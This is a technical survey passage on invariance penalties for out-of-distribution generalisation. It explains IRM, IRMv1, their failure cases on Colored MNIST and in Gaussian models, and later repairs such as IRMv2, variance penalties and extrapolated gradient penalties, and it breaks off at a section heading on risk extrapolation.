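# Invariance penalties beyond invariant risk minimisation

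## Environments, spurious features and the original penalty

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to examples with known answers, or labels, and then applies it to examples without them. The standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training examples and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss. ERM does well when new examples follow the same probability distribution as the training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call any departure from this condition a distribution shift and note that ERM may then fail severely.

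Invariance penalties are one response when the training data come from several sources or conditions, such as different hospitals, cameras or years. Each source or condition is called an environment, or a "domain" in much of the literature, and a predictor's average loss within an environment is its risk there. The penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows when some statistic of the predictor differs between environments or departs from the value it should have in all of them. This steers training towards relationships that hold in every environment.

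Some earlier penalties for deep networks pushed the features to follow the same distribution in every environment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a penalty that instead targets how the features relate to the label. They motivate it with a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can reach a low training loss by relying on the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature because its relationship to the label changes between environments. The network should have used the animal's shape.

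### Why ordinary training relies on spurious features

ERM minimises average loss, so it uses any feature that lowers that loss, whether it is the cow or the pasture behind it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found two explanations in earlier work for why models rely on the background. In the first, the stable feature only partly predicts the label, so the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use the background too. In the second, both features predict the label perfectly, but the background is simpler and gradient descent tends towards simple solutions.

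ERM can fail even without these conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues turned the MNIST handwritten digits into a two-class problem that a linear classifier could solve perfectly from the digits alone. They then appended one number, standing in for background colour, that tended to agree with the label in training and always disagreed with it at test. The classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as they made the number agree with the label more often in training. They trace the failure to two imbalances that a spurious correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. They show that linear classifiers ignore the spurious feature in such easy tasks when both imbalances are absent.

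LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a two-layer neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent can come to rely on a spurious feature. The label is the exclusive-or of two input bits, and a third bit agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third bit first, exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which slows further learning, and the exclusive-or signal stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0 on the rest, even with enough data to learn the exclusive-or on its own. The theorem covers an extreme case, in which the share of examples where the third bit disagrees with the label shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow longer. When that share is constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary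 evidence that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or as well, without forgetting the shortcut.

Making models larger does not reliably stop them from relying on spurious features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, but only 0.05 with accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup of a test in which the background and a nearby object are both misleading cues. The size and curation of the training data mattered more. The largest model tested has 3.6 billion parameters, so the study does not show whether the result holds for much larger ones.

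### What separate environments add

The common practice of shuffling data from different sources discards useful information. The original data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would be similar. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling hides which patterns are stable from writer to writer. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass varies, but pooling the two collections in equal parts leaves a single rate of 85%, which hides that variation.

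The environments must differ in how the spurious features relate to the label. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help separate invariant features from spurious ones. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) formalised this requirement for a linear model with Gaussian data, in which the label shifts the spurious features by an amount specific to each environment. If that amount is the same everywhere, no quantity of data can identify the invariant part. Their analysis also predicts that a few diverse environments can be more useful than many similar ones. They also construct cases in which the data determine the invariant part but, under an unproved hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can find it.

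*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed that invariant features cannot be learned from a mixture of sources with no given division into environments without further assumptions or outside information.

### A running example

A model with three variables is enough to test any of these methods by hand. The one below adapts an example from Arjovsky and colleagues. Its noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero.

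- X1 has variance v.
- Y = X1 + Z1, where the noise Z1 has variance n.
- X2 = Y + Z2, where the noise Z2 has variance s.

X1 is a cause of the label Y, and X2 is an effect of it. Arjovsky and colleagues tie v and n to a single number and hold s at 1. Here all three are set separately, so we can change one at a time. In the first environment they all equal 1. In the second, one of them rises to 4: s in the feature-noise shift, n in the label-noise shift, and v in the input shift. The table gives the least-squares coefficients for predicting Y in each environment.

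| Environment | v, n, s | Slope on X1 alone | Slope on X2 alone | Weights on X1 and X2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Second, feature-noise shift | 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/5 and 1/5 |
| Second, label-noise shift | 1, 4, 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/5 and 4/5 |
| Second, input shift | 4, 1, 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The slope on X1 alone never changes, but the slope on X2 alone is (v + n)/(v + n + s), which changes under all three shifts, so X2 is a spurious feature in each case.

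ERM still uses X2. On pooled data, the best weight on X2 is n/(n + s), with n and s averaged over the two environments, and X1 gets the rest. The weight on X2 is therefore 2/7 under the feature-noise shift, 5/7 under the label-noise shift and 1/2 under the input shift. Under the feature-noise shift, using X2 lowers the average training loss to 5/7, compared with 1 for X1 alone. In a new environment with s = 100, X1 alone still has a risk of 1, but the same ERM predictor has a risk of about 8.7, which grows without limit as s increases.

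Minimising the risk in the worst training environment, instead of the average risk, still produces a model that relies on X2. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that such a solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the risks, and in this example every choice of weights gives X2 a positive coefficient.

The last row of the table shows that, under the input shift, the weights on X1 and X2 together are the same in both environments. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the label's dependence on them does not. Two environments that differ only in v therefore provide evidence against using X2 by itself, but not against using it alongside X1.

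### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians used environments this way before deep learning researchers did. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself. In the paper's linear version, Y is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the weights and noise distribution are the same in every environment.

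For every subset of the input variables, the method tests whether a regression of Y on those variables has the same coefficients and the same error distribution in all environments. It reports only the variables that belong to every subset the test does not reject. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α every reported variable is a true cause. This holds because the set of true causes is itself one of the subsets, so unless the test wrongly rejects it, every reported variable must belong to it.

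This guarantee makes the method conservative. With a single environment, the empty subset passes the test, so the method reports no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify. Merging them gives each test more data but can only shrink that set.

On the running example, with unlimited data, the three shifts lead to three different outcomes:

- Under the input shift, {X1} and {X1, X2} survive. Their overlap is X1, the correct answer.
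- Under the feature-noise shift, the distribution of Y does not change at all. The empty subset survives along with {X1}, and the method reports nothing.
- Under the label-noise shift, the variance of the errors left by X1 rises from 1 to 4, so the test rejects even the true cause.

Arjovsky and colleagues raised four objections to the method, including the label-noise case. They argued that noise levels vary in real problems without changing the best prediction rule. They also wrote that the method applies only to linear models, although Peters and colleagues did outline extensions to nonlinear ones. Their other objections were that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that the method requires inputs that could sensibly be causes, which rules out pixels.

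### The invariant risk minimisation problem

Their alternative was to search over representations instead of subsets. A network consists of a representation Φ, the features it computes, and a head w, the final layer that turns those features into a prediction. The combination is an invariant predictor if the same head is optimal on top of Φ in every environment. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove that for the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, this means the average label among inputs with a given representation is the same in every environment where that representation occurs. The spread around the average may differ, so X1 qualifies under all three shifts.

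Writing Rᵉ for the risk in environment e, the invariant risk minimisation (IRM) problem is:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) over all heads w′, for every training environment e.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking one candidate Φ would require training a head to its optimum in every environment, and training a network passes through many thousands of candidates.

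### Deriving IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues first turned the constraints into a penalty by adding a term λ·D to the risk in each environment, where D measures how far w is from optimal in that environment and λ is the penalty weight. The difficult part is choosing D.

With squared loss and a linear head, the optimal head is E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY]. The squared distance from w to this head behaves badly as a penalty, though it looks like a natural choice. For the representation (X1, cX2) and the head (1, 0), which uses only X1, the squared distance in the first environment of the running example is 1/4 + 1/(4c²) when c is nonzero. It rises from 0.5 at c = 1 to 25.25 at c = 0.1, then drops to 0 at c = 0, the right answer. From any other starting point, gradient descent on this distance would drive c away from zero.

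The matrix inverse causes the trouble, so they multiplied it out:

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

This measures how badly w violates the normal equations, the linear equations that a least-squares solution satisfies. For the same representation and head it equals c²n², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

Training could still shrink the penalty toward zero without making anything invariant. Multiplying the representation by a small number γ and dividing the head by γ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies D by γ². Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing the head in advance. In principle, this does not limit which predictors the model can learn, since a flexible representation can do whatever the head would have done.

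The fixed head can even be a single number. They proved that, for linear models with convex losses, a predictor with coefficient vector u is invariant in the linear sense exactly when uᵀ∇Rᵉ(u) = 0 in every environment. That expression is the derivative of the risk when one multiplies the whole predictor by a scalar and varies the scalar around 1. With squared loss its square is D again, up to a constant factor, and unlike D it makes sense for any differentiable loss. The result is IRMv1, in which f is the entire network:

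minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ·(d/dw Rᵉ(w·f) at w = 1)² ] over f.

The scalar head is fixed at 1, so it doesn't affect predictions. The penalty uses the derivative of each environment's risk with respect to this scalar. If the loss is convex and the derivative is zero, rescaling the network's output can't lower the risk in that environment. If this holds in every environment, the same scaling is optimal in all of them.

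IRMv1's scalar test is weaker than the original constraint, which ruled out improvement by any function of the representation. Kamath and colleagues prove that every fully invariant predictor passes the test, but that some predictors pass without being invariant, which is how IRMv1's known failures arise.

In practice, one has to estimate the squared derivative from small random batches of data. Squaring a single noisy estimate would overestimate the squared derivative on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the derivatives from two separate batches of the same environment.

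### IRMv1 on the running example

For squared loss, the head gradient, which is the derivative inside the penalty, is 2E[(f − Y)f]. It is zero when the errors of the predictor f are uncorrelated with its outputs.

If f = X1, the error is −Z1, which is independent of X1, so the gradient and the penalty are 0 in every environment. If f = X2, the error is Z2, which is part of X2, and the gradient is 2s. The squared gradient is 4 in the first environment. In the second, it is 64 under the feature-noise shift and 4 under the other two shifts.

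Rescaling X2 to cX2 avoids the penalty only when c = 0. The gradient for cX2 vanishes only when c is zero or equals the slope on X2 alone, and that slope differs between the environments, so no nonzero c makes the gradient vanish in all of them. When c = 0, the predictor always outputs zero, and only the average-loss term discourages this solution.

Mixtures need a little more algebra. For f = aX1 + bX2, half the head gradient is

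(a + b)(a + b − 1)v + b(b − 1)n + b²s.

Under both the feature-noise shift and the label-noise shift, only X1 and the zero predictor have zero penalty in both environments, so a large enough penalty weight leads to the right answer. Under the input shift, the even mixture (X1 + X2)/2 also has zero penalty, and its risk is 1/2 in both environments, compared with 1 for X1. IRMv1 therefore keeps X2, as the exact IRM problem would, because those two environments contain no evidence against the mixture.

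### Colored MNIST

To test their method on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, which became the standard first test for later penalties. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 25%. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

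Label noise makes the task hard. A classifier that reads digits perfectly can predict the label only 75% of the time, so colour predicts it better in both training environments. Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for the colour, each a noisy copy of the label with its own error rate.

In the terms of the running example, Colored MNIST is a feature-noise shift, because only the reliability of the colour changes while the label noise and the mix of digits stay fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that methods matching the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve the task equally well, and would fail if the mix of digits changed. A good score on Colored MNIST is therefore evidence about only one of the three kinds of shift. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the same layout to text classification,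 with actors' names as one of the planted cues.

### Which statistic, and what it proves

The methods so far differ in what they require to stay constant. Invariant causal prediction compares the distribution of errors across environments, so it rejects the true cause under the label-noise shift. IRMv1 requires a gradient to be zero, which X1 satisfies under every shift. A different test would require only that this gradient be equal across environments. The spurious feature X2 would pass that test under the label-noise and input shifts, because its gradient is 2 in both environments.

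Later proposals replace the head gradient with average losses, full gradients, gradient variances, curvature, calibration or residuals. Wang, He and Cui observe in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) that objectives with this common aim can behave very differently in training, and that it is hard to tell how from their formulas. For each proposal, we ask which statistic should stay the same across environments, or be zero in all of them, and what meeting that condition proves about the features the predictor uses.

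## When the original penalty misses a spurious feature, and how it was repaired

A zero IRMv1 penalty means only that rescaling the predictor cannot lower its risk in any training environment. A predictor can meet this condition, or come very close, while relying heavily on a spurious feature.

### Errors that cancel

Kamath and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, using their two-bit version of Colored MNIST. The label Y, the digit bit and the colour bit are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In their example, the digit's error rate α is 0.1 in every environment, while the colour's error rate β is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. The invariant bit, the digit, is also the more reliable one, so the task looks easier than the original Colored MNIST, where colour was the better predictor.

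Take a predictor f = w₁·digit + w₂·colour. Let a = 1 − 2α be the correlation between digit and label, which is 0.8 here, and let b = 1 − 2β be the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 or 0.5. For squared loss, the head gradient is zero when

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

Only b changes between environments, and both sides are linear in b. The equation can hold for two different values of b only if the terms containing b cancel, which requires w₂(2a·w₁ − 1) = 0. If w₂ = 0, the solution is either the digit predictor, with w₁ = a, or the zero predictor. Otherwise, w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²). With a = 0.8, this gives w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331. The predictor with positive w₂ uses colour and has zero penalty.

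The table compares it with the alternatives. Losses are half the mean squared error, and in the test environment colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar-head condition | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
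| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Among the predictors with zero penalty, the one that uses colour has the lowest training loss, so IRMv1 selects it as the penalty weight grows. Raising the weight from zero moves the solution smoothly from the ERM solution towards more reliance on colour, and the resulting predictor performs worse than ERM in the test environment.

This predictor is not invariant in the full sense. When both bits equal +1, it outputs 0.956, while the average label for those inputs is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When the digit is +1 and the colour is −1, it outputs 0.294, while the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. It overshoots where the bits agree and undershoots where they disagree. The scalar test sums these errors, weighted by the outputs, and the sum is exactly zero in both environments. A head that could adjust the two outputs separately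 would detect the errors.

Adding more environments would not help, because the condition is linear in b and any two environments already determine the full set of zero-penalty predictors. Kamath and colleagues calculate that the colour-using predictor has the lowest loss in that set whenever β is below about 0.28, no matter how many such environments the training data contain.

The extra solutions exist only when a² exceeds 1/2, that is, when α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied this closed form. The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, so the problem does not arise there. With logistic loss, the failure appears when α is below 0.077. In the squared-loss example, all three nonzero predictors still classify every input by its digit, so the failure harms their confidence but not their accuracy.

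The running example avoids this failure because its noise is added to X2. Under this feature-noise shift, the changing quantity s enters the head gradient only through the term b²s, where b is now the weight on X2, and that term vanishes only when b is zero. Adding noise to X2 raises its variance, whereas flipping a bit leaves the bit's variance at 1, which is why the second solution appears only with bit flips.

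Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with these error rates. IRMv1 had clearly beaten ERM in test loss on the original version of the task, but here the two performed about the same. The theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse than ERM at an exact optimum, which did not happen here. The failure became more visible when the network processed digit and colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit model.

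Solving the exact IRM problem would remove this failure but leave others. Kamath and colleagues construct a task with two features, each of which gives an invariant predictor. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 across environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, which in the worst case does no better than always predicting zero.

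Sampling error causes another problem. Changing the flip probabilities of three environments by at most 0.005, to imitate finite data, made the exact scalar condition yield the zero predictor. IRMv1 was robust to the change at small penalty weights but abruptly collapsed to the zero predictor as the weight rose.

### How many environments are needed

The two-bit task has a single spurious feature. When there are many, a network can combine several so that their changes cancel. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments are needed to prevent this.

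In the model, the label Y is +1 or −1 and every feature is Gaussian. The invariant features have mean Y·μ_c in every environment. The d spurious features have mean Y·μₑ and variance σₑ², both of which depend on the environment e. The network's input is a one-to-one function of all the features.

Suppose there are two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1. The first has mean Y in environment one and mean 0 in environment two, and the second does the reverse. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has mean Y and noise of variance 2 in both environments. The same head is therefore optimal in both, and the sum passes even the exact IRM test. A third environment, in which neither feature is related to the label, would show that the sum is unstable too.

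A weighted sum pᵀz of the spurious features z has the same best head in every environment if there is a constant k such that pᵀμₑ = k·σₑ² for every environment e. This gives one equation per environment, with d weights to choose, so a solution exists when there are at most d environments and the means μₑ are linearly independent. Adding this sum to the invariant features gives a predictor that satisfies the IRM constraints and has lower risk than the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it instead. With more than d environments, every nonzero linear solution uses only invariant features, except in degenerate cases that have probability zero when the parameters are drawn at random.

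Rosenfeld and colleagues checked this threshold with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With fewer than six environments, IRM behaved like ERM and failed badly when the spurious correlations were reversed. With more than six, it did far better. At exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that an optimiser can easily miss.

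The threshold is hard to meet. Image datasets usually have only a handful of environments, while backgrounds, lighting and cameras can probably vary in far more ways.

### A spurious feature used only on rare inputs

For nonlinear representations, having more than d environments may still not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that discards the spurious features on almost all of the training data and keeps them everywhere else.

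When σₑ² = 1, a Gaussian sample in d dimensions usually lies about √d from its mean. A ball of radius √(εd) around the mean, with ε a little above 1, therefore contains nearly all the samples.

1. Draw such a ball around μₑ and another around −μₑ, for each training environment.
2. If an input's spurious features fall inside any ball, output only the invariant features and set the rest to zero.
3. If they fall outside all the balls, output everything, and let the head use the weights that ERM would have chosen.

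The share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With d = 100 and ε = 2, p is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. Inside the balls, the predictor is the optimal invariant one, and its contribution to the gradient cancels. Only the rare inputs outside them contribute, so the gradient is of order p. IRMv1 squares the gradient, so the penalty is of order p², or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ before factors that depend on d and on the size of the means. Even with a weight of a million, the penalty remains very small. The ERM predictions on the rare inputs also lower the average loss a little, which favours this solution over the truly invariant one.

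Inputs outside the balls are rare in training, but nearly all test inputs fall there if the new environment's mean is far enough from every training mean and its negative. The predictor then behaves like ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that if the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%. The required distance is of order √d, which is also the typical distance between training means drawn from a Gaussian, so the new environment need not be unusual. They extend the construction to several rival penalties, including one on the variance of the risks.

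This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent would find it, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a network towards balls around particular means. As Kamath and colleagues point out, the example also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. Still, it shows that a tiny IRMv1 penalty, even one measured on unlimited data, does not guarantee that a nonlinear network will ignore spurious features in other environments.

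### Penalising the excess risk

One repair keeps IRM's condition but measures violations of it differently. IRMv1 measures the slope of the risk at the current head. IRMv2, a variant for squared loss, measures how much higher the risk is with the current head than with the best head for that environment.

For a representation Φ, let G = E[ΦΦᵀ] be its Gram matrix in one environment, which records the size of the features and how they overlap. Let wₑ be the best head there. The normal equations give E[ΦY] = G·wₑ, so the risk of any head w is

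R(w) = wᵀGw − 2wᵀG·wₑ + E[Y²].

Setting w = wₑ gives the lowest possible risk, E[Y²] − wₑᵀG·wₑ. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

R(w) − R(wₑ) = (w − wₑ)ᵀG(w − wₑ) = ‖G^(1/2)(w − wₑ)‖².

This excess risk is the IRMv2 penalty. It lies between ‖w − wₑ‖², the distance Arjovsky and colleagues rejected when deriving IRMv1, and D = ‖G(w − wₑ)‖², the one they adopted. IRMv2 also replaces the fixed head with the head that minimises the pooled risk. For a given representation, the penalty and the pooled risk differ only by a constant, so the same head minimises both.

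To compare the two penalties, write u = G^(1/2)(w − wₑ). The excess risk is uᵀu, and D is uᵀGu. If m and M are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G, then

m × (excess risk) ≤ D ≤ M × (excess risk).

When m is close to zero, D can be tiny even though the head's excess risk is large. One example is the representation (X1, cX2) with head (1, 0), from the derivation of IRMv1. In the first environment of the running example, D is c². At c = 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue of G is about 0.02 and D is only 0.01, yet the excess risk is 0.5, because the best head on both features would halve the risk from 1 to 1/2. D is small only because the representation scales X2 down.

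Under the label-noise shift, IRMv2 separates the two features correctly:

- For X2 alone, the best slopes are 2/3 and 5/6, and the mean squares of X2 are 3 and 6. The pooled slope is (3 × 2/3 + 6 × 5/6)/9 = 7/9. The summed penalty is 3(7/9 − 2/3)² + 6(7/9 − 5/6)² = 1/18, or about 0.056.
- For X1 alone, the best slope is 1 in both environments, so the penalty is 0.

Using X2 instead of X1 lowers the summed risk from 5 to 14/9, and the penalty on X2 is so small that X1 has the lower objective only if the penalty weight exceeds 62.

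A related variant, IRMv1A, retains the gradient penalty and gives each environment its own weight, 1/(λ₀ + m). The constant λ₀ keeps the weight finite, and training recomputes m as the representation changes. In the example with c = 0.1, setting λ₀ to zero gives a weight of about 50, which raises the penalty from 0.01 to about 0.5, close to the excess risk.

The same analysis explains part of Rosenfeld's counterexample. The coordinates that hold spurious features are zero except on a set of probability p, so their entries in G are of order p, while those of the invariant features are of order 1. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest therefore grows at least as fast as 1/p, which makes G ill-conditioned. As a result, the head can be far from optimal on the spurious coordinates while the gradient is almost zero.

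Measuring excess risk helps less than this diagnosis might suggest. With squared loss, an error of ordinary size on coordinates whose Gram entries are of order p adds excess risk of order p. The penalty therefore rises from order p² to order p, or from about 10⁻¹¹ to a few millionths in the example. Dividing the gradient penalty by m, as IRMv1A does, has a similar effect. Any average over the training data gives little weight to very rare inputs. If they occur at a rate of 4 in a million, a training set of 50,000 examples would probably contain none of them, and every penalty computed from it would miss the problem.

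Kamath's counterexample also applies to the excess-risk penalty. If we treat the colour-using predictor as a one-feature representation, its best slope is 1 in both environments, so its excess risk is zero. A linear head cannot correct the two kinds of error separately, regardless of how the penalty measures the head's shortfall.

A drawback of IRMv2 is that gradient descent on the penalty cannot gradually remove a coordinate. The penalty does not depend on a feature's scale, so its value for (X1, cX2) is the same for every nonzero c and drops to zero only at c = 0. Its gradient with respect to c is therefore zero whenever c is nonzero. Gradient descent can still reduce the penalty by changing how features mix within a single coordinate.

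### When the invariant features determine the label

A different failure arises when the invariant features contain all the information the input has about the label. This is probably the case for most human-labelled images, since the annotator looks at the animal, and the background adds nothing once the animal's shape is known. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls such features fully informative. In the original Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative, because the labels are noisy and colour carries extra information about them.

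Linear regression has no difficulty with full information. In the running example, full information means n = 0, so the ERM weight on X2, n/(n + s), is zero. Classification is harder because many predictors can make no errors. For example, if the label equals an invariant bit and a spurious bit usually agrees with it, any linear classifier that gives the invariant bit more weight than the spurious one classifies every training example correctly. With error rate as the loss, each such classifier is optimal in every environment, so they all satisfy the IRM constraints, even with infinitely many environments.

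Ahuja and colleagues add a second penalty to choose between these classifiers. It draws on the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what it needs to predict the label and compress everything else. Keeping both bits takes more information than keeping one, so among the error-free representations the invariant bit alone has the lowest entropy. Entropy is hard to optimise directly. For a given variance, however, a Gaussian has the largest entropy, so they penalise the variance of the network's output instead:

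minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ·(head gradient)² + γ·Var(f) ].

A small calculation shows how this removes the spurious bit. Code both bits as ±1 and let them agree 90% of the time. Suppose the classifier's output must have the correct sign and a size of at least 1 on every example. A weight of 1 on the invariant bit alone meets this requirement, and the output has variance 1. Weights of 1.5 on the invariant bit and 0.5 on the spurious bit also meet it, but the variance is 3.7. Giving weight to the spurious bit requires a larger weight on the invariant bit to keep the output large enough when the bits disagree.

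The variance penalty also speeds up training. Without it, gradient descent would eventually discard the spurious bit in this two-bit problem, but very slowly. In one setting that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, by the time training with the penalty has reduced the spurious weight to a thousandth of the invariant one, the ratio under plain ERM is still at least 0.09.

Compression can also select the wrong feature. If the label is the exclusive-or of two invariant bits plus some noise, a single spurious bit may predict it better and have lower entropy than the invariant pair, so the invariance penalty is essential. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the data, the exact version of their combined objective works in linear models with either fully or partially informative features. For fully informative features, the values that the invariant features take in a new environment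 must already have occurred in training. Without that overlap, if the two classes are strictly separated in training, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because more than one boundary could have produced the same data.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. On a synthetic linear version of the cow-and-camel task, the error rate was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRMv1 and 0% for the variance penalty, with or without the invariance penalty. On a noisy regression task, where the theory favours IRM, adding the variance penalty raised IRMv1's mean squared error slightly, from 11.2 to 11.7, while ERM's was 13.4. On a third task, every method performed close to chance.

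The small loss in regression occurs because the variance penalty shrinks the predictor's slope. If a model uses X1 alone and minimises squared loss plus γ times the output variance, its best slope is 1/(1 + γ), whereas the head gradient is zero at a slope of 1. The two penalties therefore compete, and the right balance depends on how informative the invariant features are, which is usually unknown.

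The addition does not repair Kamath's counterexample either. For any predictor there with zero head gradient, the loss equals (1 − V)/2, where V is the output variance. Adding γV gives 1/2 + (γ − 1/2)V. If γ is below 1/2, the objective falls as variance rises, so it is lower for the colour-using predictor than for the digit predictor. If γ is above 1/2, the objective rises with variance, so it is lower for the zero predictor than for either of the others. No value of γ makes the digit predictor the unique minimiser.

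### Extrapolating the penalty

The most recent of these repairs, from *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025), addresses environments that are too similar. The paper first shows that if the summed training risk is at most δ, and the slope of the risk with respect to the head changes at a rate of at most L, then the squared head gradient is at most 2Lδ in every environment. A nonnegative risk that is near zero cannot be steep, because following the slope downhill would take it below zero. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has a small IRMv1 penalty, whatever features it uses.

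Their remedy is to evaluate the penalty on environments that do not exist. If two environments have colour agreeing with the label in 80% and 90% of images, then taking twice the second distribution and subtracting the first describes an environment with 100% agreement. The reverse combination gives 70%. The technique comes from risk extrapolation, a penalty on average losses. It needs a statistic that is linear in the data distribution, and the squared average gradient is not. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square each example's gradient before averaging:

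Jₑ = E[(derivative of the example's loss with respect to the head)²].

This is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty. They propose two ways to use it. The first, mm-IRMv1, takes the largest value of Σ αₑJₑ over all weights αₑ that sum to 1 and are each at least a chosen minimum, which may be negative. With two environments and a minimum of −1, this is twice the larger J minus the smaller. The second, v-IRMv1, adds γ times the variance of the Jₑ to their sum.

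Yoshida and Slavakis tested v-IRMv1 and mm-IRMv1 on a ten-feature linear model close to the running example, making the two training environments progressively more alike. For a moderately similar pair, mm-IRMv1 cut the squared error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. For the most similar pair, it cut the error only from 1.42 to 1.01, while a model that gave the causal features no weight would have an error of 1. On Colored MNIST with a larger network, test accuracy was 64.7% for IRMv1, 68.1% for v-IRMv1 and 66.8% for mm-IRMv1. IRMv1's training penalty fell almost to zero in those runs even though its test accuracy stayed below that of the other two, as expected from the bound. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute the weaker results of mm-IRMv1 on image data to its use of a maximum, because the environment that attains the maximum can change suddenly during training.

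A drawback of squaring before averaging is that the invariant predictor no longer has zero penalty. For f = X1 in the running example, Jₑ is 4nv, which reflects noise that no predictor can remove. The next table compares X1 with the ERM predictor under two of the shifts.

| Shift and predictor | J, first environment | J, second environment | Sum | Variance | mm penalty, minimum −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
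| Feature-noise, X1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature-noise, ERM | 2.9 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Label-noise, X1 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| Label-noise, ERM | 5.5 | 12.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 19.7 |

Extrapolation works as intended under the feature-noise shift. The sum alone slightly favours ERM, but the variance and the maximum both favour X1. Under the label-noise shift, every column from the sum onwards favours ERM, which also has the lower average loss, so no penalty weight can make X1 the better choice. IRMv1 handled this shift correctly. Yoshida and Slavakis kept the label noise constant across environments in their linear tests, so those tests could not have revealed the problem.

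## Equal average loss across environments

The extrapolation that Yoshida and Slavakis applied to gradients came from a simpler kind of penalty, which compares only the average loss in each environment. A predictor that uses only stable relationships should have about the same average loss everywhere, whereas one that relies on a spurious feature does well where the feature is reliable and badly where it is not. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues turned this idea into two training objectives, MM-REx and V-REx, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020).

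### Two ways to equalise the risks

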